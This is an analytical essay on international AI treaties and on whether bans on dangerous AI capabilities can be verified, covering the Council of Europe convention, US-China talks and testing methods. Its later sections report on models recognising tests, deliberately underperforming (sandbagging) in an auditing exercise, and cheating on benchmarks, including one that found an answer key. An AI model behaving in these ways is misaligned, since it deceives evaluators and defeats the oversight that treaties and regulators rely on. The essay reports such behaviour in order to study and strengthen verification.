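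Only one paragraph deals with bans. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. It would breach the paragraph by never making the assessment, but it could make one in good faith, ban nothing and still comply. The drafters add that a state should consider a ban only for unacceptable risks, and should review any ban in case the risk has fallen.

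#### Companies, laboratories and armies

The convention is least demanding about private companies. Each party must apply the convention in full to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

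The Council of Europe's AI convention lets states address the risks of private companies' AI through "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the treaty's obligations to those companies. According to the explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones. The Seabed Disputes Chamber expected more of states that sponsor mining companies. The convention's drafters expect states that choose the looser option to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no date for this.

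Three exemptions narrow the treaty further. It does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although other international law still governs them. The treaty also leaves out research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a company in a state bound by the convention trains a model that can help make a pathogen. No article forbids the model itself. If the company keeps it in the laboratory, the research exemption probably applies and the government has no duty under Article 16, though it has a loosely worded duty to exchange information with other parties about risks that arise in research. If the company releases the model, the government must address the risk and may try to do so through voluntary undertakings. If the army adopts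 the model for defence, the convention does not apply.

#### A disputed label

Article 4 requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with a state's existing human rights obligations. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that states may choose their means provided the result conforms, and that "this is an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". An obligation of means is another name for an obligation of conduct, so this is a rare case of AI treaty drafters using the legal distinction explicitly.

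The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* finds the comment confusing. If the required result is that AI harms nobody's rights, calling the duty an obligation of result must be wrong, because harm alone does not breach human rights law. A breach also depends on what the state knew, whether there was a causal link, and what the state could reasonably have done. If the required result is only that the state has regulated AI, the label is correct but gives a government very little guidance, since the government still decides what the regulation contains. The article infers that the drafters were unsure how demanding the duty should be, or could not agree.

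Alternatively, the drafters may have been using the words in Ago's sense, since the comment stresses the state's free choice of means. The report does not mention Ago, so this is a guess. If it is right, the comment concerns a state's choice of methods and leaves open whether a careful state can be in breach. The report is also not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, according to its opening lines, so a court could disagree with it.

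#### The bans that negotiators removed

Early drafts of the convention were closer to an outcome ban. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* article traces the changes through the published drafts. The first, from June 2022, distinguished levels of risk and provided for full or partial bans on systems with unacceptable risk, in some cases only after regulators had found no other way to reduce the risk. It also provided for national authorities whose supervision could lead to a ban. Negotiators dropped the risk levels early in the process, and the February 2023 draft no longer let supervision lead to a ban.

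The states' negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders cannot say exactly why the duties are broad. Some critics blame the participation of non-member states such as the United States for weakening the text. Public documents give more general reasons. A 2020 feasibility study by the committee that did the preparatory work favoured a framework convention, which sets out broad principles, over a more detailed treaty. Its reasons were that detailed duties might be premature, that states would be more willing to accept broad ones, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The explanatory report adds that legal systems differ and that people use AI in an extremely wide range of settings.

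### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have made much shorter commitments to each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry published a one-page statement. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes the Chinese statement as light on details. According to the report, the two sides will set up a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents, discuss risks and benefits, and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

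Setting up a channel is a specified measure and very easy to check. But the Associated Press mentions no duty to report incidents, no definition of an incident and no deadline for reporting one. A duty to notify would also be a specified measure, and far more useful. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on such a duty for nuclear accidents in a 1986 convention, which obliges a state to notify "forthwith" the countries its accident may affect.

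The channel is probably not a legal obligation. The International Court of Justice held in 1978 that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances. Here each government issued its own statement, which makes it harder to argue that they made a binding agreement. By contrast, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crises, according to the Chinese readout.

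Neither government has published its reasons for starting with a channel, but the preparations suggest one. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Officials can open a line of communication before they agree on such definitions, but they need them to write a ban on a class of models, and using the same words, "super intelligence", does not give them a definition.

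The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke noted in a December article that China's account has a broader phrase, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

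If Bessent's sentence were a treaty clause, it would impose an obligation of result, because a single military decision taken without a person would break it. It would also be hard to apply, because a government could point out that an officer who approves eighty machine-selected targets in ten minutes is involved in some sense. A narrower written precedent is the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, published by the White House in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also political, but each side can at least hold the other to its text.

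### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have worked on human control in much more detail. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and their chair has maintained a two-tier draft known as the rolling text. Under the draft, states would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, for example because nobody can direct them at a military target. For other autonomous weapons, states would keep a degree of human judgement and control that suits the context, and take measures such as limiting an attack's targets, duration and area, training operators, and reviewing a new weapon's legality.

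The prohibition is an outcome ban, so a state that used such a weapon would be in breach however carefully it had tested it. Legal reviews and training are specified measures, although a court would probably look at their quality. "Context-appropriate" control is closer to due diligence, since what is appropriate depends on the circumstances of each attack.

Negotiators may find a ban easier to accept here for two reasons, neither of which applies well to AI models in general. States buy and fire the weapons themselves, so they do not have to answer for a company they may know little about. The ban also adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a more ambitious ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to attack people. It would outlaw weapons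 some governments believe they can use legally.

Even the modest version is far from adoption. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but left open whether it will be binding. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement.

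### Proposals built on regulators and frameworks

Researchers have proposed several treaties that would require states to take measures. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), an early and influential design, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries for meeting international oversight standards. The organization would leave companies and individual AI projects to national regulators. In aviation, an international body similarly audits whether each country supervises its airlines properly.

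Certification turns a duty of diligence into something close to a duty to take specified measures. The organisation would judge in advance whether a country regulates AI well and announce the result. Other governments could then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. A country with no certificate could therefore lose trade without anyone having to prove a breach in court. The design depends on the standards, though, because a country would keep its certificate if a model passed every required test and still had a dangerous capability.

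Another popular model is the framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and institutions and add precise obligations later in protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue that a framework convention may be the most tractable form for a global AI treaty. They recommend a hybrid, with a wide scope from the start and specific obligations on the issues where states already agree. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues made a related proposal in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their framework would cover the benefits of AI as well as its global risks, and protocols could deal with urgent dangers sooner.

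A framework treaty leaves the choice between requiring measures and requiring outcomes to later protocols, which can contain either. The climate regime began with general commitments in 1992 and added emission caps in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows the same approach, since its preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues. A pathogen rule could in principle become a protocol to such a treaty. The risk is that states never agree on the protocol and remain bound only by duties vague enough for all of them to have accepted.

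In November 2026 Martin and Kelly argued on Just Security for constraining how developers build AI. Such rules could take either of the lighter forms of duty. A limit on the size of a training run would be specific enough to check, while a duty to develop AI responsibly would leave a court to decide what that means.

### Proposals built on bans

Campaigners have mostly asked for outcomes. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It also proposes narrower bans on systems that improve other AI systems and on systems that can break out of the environment in which their developers run them. ControlAI argues that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, and that a mistake could lead to human extinction. If this is right, a government's careful but unsuccessful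 effort would be worth very little.

Besides its prohibitions, the plan calls for a licensing system and limits on computing power. Day-to-day enforcement would rely mostly on these specified measures, because an inspector can count chips more easily than measure how close a model is to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty similarly combines prohibitions with specified measures.

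The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is broader and less specific. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed it to urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have robust enforcement. They said this was urgent because meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years.

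The organisers leave the exact lines to governments, but they suggest some examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons, and others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human permission. A state can ban a use and punish those responsible, much as it does under many existing laws. A limit on a system's behaviour is more like the pathogen ban, because a developer might breach it without intending to or even noticing.

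A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. This is an outcome ban with a condition for lifting it, and it would need a procedure for deciding when scientists agree. The bills introduced in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2026 to ban superintelligence apply the same idea at the national level.

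### Do governments prefer measures and campaigners outcomes?

The texts seem to fall into two groups. The agreements governments have adopted consist almost entirely of duties to take measures, while campaigners want bans. The best evidence that this difference is not a coincidence is the history of the Council of Europe's convention, in which the same negotiators, working on the same subject, started with bans and ended with a duty to assess the need for them.

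The division is less neat among the proposals, which governments did not negotiate. Trager and colleagues rely on certification, and Villalobos and Maas on a framework with specific additions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* similarly includes audits. Campaigners want licences and compute limits as well as prohibitions. The choice of duty seems to depend on what the drafters fear most. People who expect a catastrophe from the mere existence of a system ask for a ban on it, while those concerned with a wider range of harms tend to want better regulators.

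Governments accept outcome bans in some settings. The EU's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI, and the Geneva draft contains a prohibition. In both cases, whoever must obey the ban controls the forbidden act, whether it is a company choosing how to use a system or an army choosing what to fire. No adopted international agreement addresses dangerous capabilities, so there is no direct evidence of what governments would accept on that subject. The sample is also small, consisting of one treaty that is not in force and an incident channel that may not be legally binding.

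Governments also use stronger language when it does not bind them. The wording closest to requiring an outcome, that humans must "always" be involved or in control, comes from Shenzhen, where nobody signed anything on the point. The Council of Europe's convention, which would create legal duties for states that ratify it, typically uses phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate". Sixteen companies behaved similarly at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. No court can enforce this promise, which is stricter than anything in the convention.

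The reasons behind these choices matter more to the substitution claim than the count does. The claim rests on verification, but the European negotiators wrote that they wanted flexibility, wide participation and room for innovation, and that they worried about writing detailed rules too early. They therefore chose measures that states could adapt, and the duties that deal most directly with risk became duties of due diligence, which are hard for an outsider to check. Another government could easily check the declaration, the periodic report and the existence of an oversight body, but a state could have all three in place while its companies trained models that nobody had tested.

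## Can a ban on building a dangerous capability be verified?

The substitution claim assumes that nobody can verify a ban on building a dangerous capability. To find out whether an AI company's model breaks the ban in the pathogen example, an inspector would have to know which abilities the treaty forbids, get access to the model, and have a test that will bring out the forbidden ability if the model has it. She would then have to work out how much the result proves. She could fail at any of these steps, and some are much harder than others.

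### What does the treaty forbid?

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that nobody can apply a rule that refers only to the final harm until that harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to apply it. Her objection holds as a point about proof, because no inspector could show in advance that a particular model could cause extinction. Such a model would still break the rule before it caused any harm.

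Hernandez uses "outcome" for the final harm. The pathogen ban forbids an earlier outcome, the existence of a certain model, so a state can breach it years before anyone falls ill. The ban therefore meets her main demand, that the law should prohibit the precursors of a catastrophe. Other laws already work this way. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

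Hernandez also wants the precursors to be precisely defined, and she takes her examples from nuclear arms control: no test explosion of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These thresholds have less legal force than she implies. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, the plutonium and uranium figures are the amounts that international inspectors aim to detect if a state diverts them, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting states. They do show what a usable threshold looks like, because an inspector can measure something like the weight of plutonium. For AI, Hernandez suggests autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as possible thresholds. She stresses that these are only illustrations, and none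 of them has a unit of measurement.

She wants precision because she has seen how companies treat vague rules. Multinationals avoid tax right up to the point of evasion, and she thinks AI companies would likewise push a loosely worded ban to its limit and pay the occasional fine as a cost of doing business.

Her post drew more than sixty comments. One reader said that most of the proposals they had seen already use concrete limits, on training compute or on the number of advanced chips anyone may own. Hernandez accepted that her claim had been too broad and said she had been thinking of campaigners' slogans. Another reader argued that governments should start with a definition that is too wide and narrow it as they learn more, because waiting for an accurate one uses up the time in which a ban would be useful. Hernandez agreed that nobody could wait for a perfect definition.

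Another commenter would ban every system unless its developer could show that it lacked the dangerous capability, for instance by having trained it only on narrow data such as protein structures. Somebody replied that, by that logic, a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon until proven otherwise. Physicists can rule out the tap water because they know that a kilogram of material is too little for a bomb, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Which systems count as safe also depends on the danger. A model trained only on proteins is unlikely to lead to AGI, but a drafter worried about pathogens might well want to examine it.

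The sharpest disagreement was over whether precise wording helps at all. One commenter cited the US ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features in detail. The commenter thought much of the list concerned how a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and preferred a list of forbidden acts plus a ban on any newly discovered way of building a superintelligence. A lawyer working in Tokyo made a similar case, citing the Japanese tax authority, which keeps its rules ambiguous and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. Hernandez answered that company lawyers would be told to find a way around whatever governments sign, and that companies would move dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

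Her argument looks stronger for a treaty. Japan has one tax authority, whose decisions bind taxpayers unless a court overturns them. States seldom give an outside body that kind of power, so under a vague ban each government would interpret its own duties. A treaty could still back up a precise list with a general prohibition, as the MIRI draft does, to cover methods the drafters did not foresee.

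#### The pathogen ban needs a definition too

"Able to help someone make a pathogen" is more specific than "able to cause extinction", but it is not yet a definition, because even a search engine helps a little. The drafters have to specify whom the model must help, with what tasks, and how much more those people could achieve with it than without it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds in its safety policy that show how much depends on the wording. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. It had called its CB-2 verdict on the earlier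 Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A treaty that adopted the CB-1 wording would put at least one existing model in breach on the day it took effect. Under the CB-2 wording, compliance would depend on a question that the developer could not answer confidently even with full access to the model. Researchers who design verification schemes tend to set this problem aside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, examines how governments could check a ban on certain kinds of research but takes no position on where the banned category begins.

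### What access would the inspector need?

The ban concerns what a model can do, so inspectors have to test the model without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards. Testing only the public product would mostly show how well the filters work, and anyone who has the model itself can easily remove them.

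She also needs a large computing budget and, later evidence suggests, permission to train the model further. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by the access it requires. Outsiders can study a model's behaviour through the ordinary paid interface, but they usually need the company's cooperation to examine its internal workings. A treaty can oblige states to secure all of this, so access depends mainly on what governments will agree to. Checking that the company has handed over the right model is a separate task.

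### Why is a clean test weak evidence?

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows only that it did not do the task this time. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a formal version of this asymmetry. Testing behaviour can establish that a model draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it is unable to draw one unless the model cooperates. This is because a model that can tell two things apart can always answer as if it could not, while the reverse is impossible. The proof covers only the ability to tell things apart, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success at it. It also assumes the worst case, in which the model responds exactly as a weaker one would. How far ordinary tests fall short is an empirical question, and researchers have found several ways in which they do.

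#### Small budgets hide abilities

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and testers normally cap the number a model may use on each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the effect of raising these caps. *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks could be completed only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

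In an earlier study of simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that using ten times as many tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular sophistication from the operator. If a model's score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

But cybersecurity may be an extreme case. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written. Laboratory biology gives slower feedback, so the effect may be smaller for a pathogen rule, although some of the work happens entirely on a computer.

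Tests can also be too easy. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours, and AISI reported that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had near-100% success rates on its longest tasks. When a model scores that high, testers can no longer tell the limit of its ability, and a claim that it falls below some higher threshold is guesswork.

#### Models improve after testing

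*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model without a description of the test set-up is really a claim about the set-up. Citing the testing organisation Apollo Research, it notes that models which fail when given only a bare question often succeed with tools and software built around them.

People keep building new tools after an inspection. One commenter on Hernandez's post recalled that OpenAI announced a model that reasoned at length before answering, which sharply improved its mathematics and coding. About four months later, university researchers could add the same skill to an existing model for under $5,000. Computing also gets cheaper, and AISI expects some abilities that are now too expensive to use to become accessible as the price per token falls.

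A clean result therefore applies only to the time of the test. A ban on "building" a capable model leaves open whether a state is in breach if a model becomes capable later. Suppose a company trains a model that genuinely fails every test, and two years later an unrelated developer's software enables it to design pathogens. On a strict reading, the state is now in breach, although nobody on its territory has done anything since the inspection. Drafters could count a model as capable if foreseeable improvements would make it so, but the inspector would then have to predict what others will invent.

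#### Models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure the models' ability to tell tests from real use, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

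Evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it remarks that it is in a test. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

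Most of this research concerns how models behave, while a capability ban concerns what they can do. A familiar worry is that a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, but to spoil a capability evaluation it would have to do badly on purpose. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the claim that a model can do something holds up even if the model knew it was being tested, but the claim that it stays below the danger level may not. A government needs to make the second claim under the ban.

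#### Somebody may want the test to fail

A company or government that is breaking the treaty has a reason to make its model look weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise close to this situation, run by AISI staff and colleagues. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests to conceal an ability), and another team had to identify those two. All the tasks were ordinary benchmarks with clear answers.

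In the first phase, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as suspicious and cleared one of the two that were sandbagging. In the second phase, they were allowed to train the models, and they classified two correctly.

The exercise involved one team of auditors and only a few models, all built from the same base model, so it can't establish a general detection rate. Inspectors should be encouraged, though, that a small amount of extra training on the task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The training also improved some of the honest models, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbagging ones. But a treaty that bans a capability does not require anyone to prove concealment. If slight training is enough to make a model able to help with a pathogen, the inspector has good grounds to call it capable, whatever the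 developer intended. The treaty would have to define how much training an inspector can use before it counts as teaching the ability rather than revealing it.

### How much does a clean result prove?

The inspector can put rough numbers on her doubt. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let s be the detection rate, the chance that the test comes out positive if the model has it, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it comes out positive if the model does not. After a clean test, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is:

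P(capability | clean test) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p = 0.2, s = 0.7 and f = 0.05, then 200 of every 1,000 models have the capability, and the test catches 140 of them and misses 60. It falsely flags 40 of the 800 models that lack the capability and clears the other 760. Of the 820 models with clean results, 60 have the capability, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 20% to about 7%.

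These inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them for a pathogen test. The next table shows how the answer changes with s when p and f are fixed. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of ten such models cleared by inspectors has the capability, assuming the models are independent.

| Detection rate s | Chance that a cleared model has the capability | Chance that at least one of ten cleared models has it |
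| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 3% |

When s equals f, as in the top row, the test is worthless because capable and harmless models pass equally often. The last column matters most for a treaty, because a ban covers every model on a state's territory and one capable model violates it. At a detection rate of 0.7, the chance that ten cleared models are all harmless is slightly below 50%. To reduce the chance that a given cleared model is capable to below 1%, inspectors would need a test that detects more than 96% of capable models.

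Treaty drafters should therefore care far more about the quality of a test than about whether somebody ran one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion for tests that count harmful answers. She compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, a run of 520 questions with no harmful answers shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. If it is below roughly one answer in 70,000, even 100,000 questions with no harmful answers would shift the odds by less than a factor of 2. Kaur does not claim that dangerous biological answers are that rare, because nobody knows how common they are.

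Her remedy is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. One trial of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as thousands of routine questions. In the formula, a clean result multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), so the inspector gains by raising s, provided f does not rise with it.

Repeating a test helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. Two independent tests with the same s and f would cut the doubt in the example from 7% to about 2%. But if the model conceals its ability in the same way both times, or both tests lack the same tool, the second clean result adds almost nothing. A treaty that counted tests would treat these two cases the same.

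#### Rivals will read the same result differently

The formula also depends on p, and the parties to a treaty will not agree on p. Suppose a friendly government thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, and a rival thinks the chance is 50%. Both see a clean result from the same test, with s = 0.7 and f = 0.05. If both reason correctly, the friendly government now puts the chance below 2%, while the rival puts it at 24%. A better test narrows this gap (at s = 0.95 the rival's estimate falls to 5%), so improving the detection rate can also help the parties agree on whether the ban is being kept.

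Nobody can estimate s with much confidence either. To measure it, testers need a set of models known to have the capability, including some whose makers tried to hide it. The sandbagging exercise did this on a small scale with harmless tasks. States could commission larger exercises like it before they sign a treaty, and publish the share of capable models that each test detects.

### Does that make the ban unverifiable?

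Inspectors can prove a breach if a model performs the forbidden task in front of them, even if it failed at the task in many earlier tests. According to Kaur, a reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce a given output by some method, but failing to find an example is very weak evidence that it can't.

A single positive result falls short of proof, though. In the worked example, the test flags 180 of the thousand models, and 40 of those are harmless, so a flagged model has a 78% probability of having the capability. That would be weak grounds for accusing a government. False alarms can also arise in practice when models cheat and so look more able than they are. According to The Decoder, AISI found that leading models cheated in roughly 8% to 14% of runs in its cybersecurity tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which public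 benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. Inspectors can deal with this by repeating the task under fresh conditions and checking how the model reached its answer. If that brought the false-alarm rate down to one in a thousand, a flagged model in the example would have the capability with a probability above 99%.

The pathogen rule has a further difficulty. No responsible tester will ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works, so testers use stand-ins. In one outside evaluation of GPT-6.2, which was released in late 2026, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). An accused government could accept that its model did well in the simulation but deny that this breaks the treaty. The parties can prevent that defence by including the stand-in in the definition,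 so that a model that passes an agreed set of harmless tasks counts as capable. They could then prove a breach, but they would be banning a test score that may not track the danger perfectly.

Evidence can also come from use. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that the company acted voluntarily. Records of such use show that people are trying to get this help, and sometimes show what the model gave them. An inspector could compare the model's answers with the treaty's definition of the banned capability. But the company holds the records, and an inspector would see them only if the treaty gave her the right. The clearest evidence from use would be an actual pathogen, but by then the ban would already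 have failed at its purpose.

Tests cannot prove compliance with a ban on building a dangerous AI capability. Each test that finds nothing makes it less likely that a model has the capability, but no number of them can rule it out. Chemical weapons bans have the same limitation, since nobody can prove that a country has no hidden stockpile, and states have still agreed to them. A ban on an AI capability is not unverifiable in the sense that inspectors could never catch a violation. They could never be certain of compliance, but that is true of most arms control. The more serious objection is that the remaining doubt is too large, and too hard to measure, for a government to rely on the ban for its security.

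That version currently has good support. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that verified limits on developing and using advanced AI face problems that may have no technical solution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the paper behind the MIRI draft, gives a more hopeful view of one part of the task. It describes checking whether someone is creating a new AI as much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. But an inspector who discovers a training run still doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do, so this advantage applies to a ban on all new models above some size. A ban limited to models with one dangerous capability would permit most training runs, and inspectors would have to test the resulting models.

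A weak test may still discourage cheating, because a government considering a violation will weigh the chance of being caught. If s is 0.7, a state that submits a forbidden model faces a 70% chance of a positive test. Many governments would not take that risk, even though a negative result cannot completely clear an honest state. The deterrent weakens if the developer has trained the model to conceal its ability, and it disappears if the state never submits the model.

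## Can inspectors verify that the required measures were taken?

The testing clause requires a government to have its companies' large models tested and to report the results. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The substitution claim depends on this.

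Suppose a government reports that a company's newest model took an agreed set of biology tests in March and scored 12%. An inspector who wants to confirm that the government met its duty has to find out four things:

- whether anyone ran the tests
- whether they ran them on the right model
- whether they ran them well enough
- whether they tested every model that the treaty covers

According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, the EU, the US and China already have rules under which developers report what their systems can do, but this self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

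### Did someone test the right model?

The company holds nearly all the evidence that a test took place, including the model, the questions it received and the answers it gave. An inspector can attend the test or run it herself to confirm that it happened. But she would see only answers on a screen, so she could not tell whether they came from the company's newest model or a weaker one.

To identify a model, an inspector needs its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. A computer can turn the weights into a short code called a hash, which changes if even one of the numbers does. If the tested model and the model the company's customers use have the same hash, they are the same model. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the company won't give them to a foreign inspector, and she won't want to rely on a hash that the company's computer produced.

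Baker and colleagues describe a feature of some AI chips, Confidential Computing, that could let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company her questions. The company encrypts its weights and the inspector encrypts her test questions. The chip decrypts both only for a single program, whose code both sides have read in advance. The program runs the test, the chip signs the result with a secret key stored inside it, and both sides see the score. To confirm that the right model was tested, Scher and Thiergart would check that the weights and code in the protected test match those the company used in training or deployment.

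Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and AISI has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A pilot among willing partners is weak evidence of how well the technology would resist a government that wanted to cheat. Anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip could sign false results, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

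For now, the inspector has to trust that the chip works as its designer promised. She also has to trust that the company doesn't change the model after the test, unless the treaty requires a new test after every significant change.

Inspectors can more easily check whether a test was good enough if the treaty describes the test. They can then confirm that the tester used the agreed questions, tools and computing budget, but not that the test would have revealed a hidden ability. The same problem makes a ban hard to verify. If the treaty requires only that a system be "tested", inspectors have no procedure to check against.

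### How would inspectors find a model that nobody declared?

A government can produce records to prove that it tested a model, but it cannot use records to prove that it has no other models. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this asymmetry among the main challenges for AI agreements.

Baker and colleagues' answer is to account for computing power. Organisations that own or use large groups of AI chips would declare, confidentially, what they own and what they do with it. Inspectors would then check four claims:

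- The company really did the work it declared.
- The declared models have the properties the rule requires, such as a completed test with an acceptable result.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to break the treaty will cheat on the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would catch a false statement 90% of the time on three claims but 20% of the time on a claim about hidden data centres, they have about a 20% chance of catching a government determined to cheat.

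Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four claims, so that one layer can detect what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
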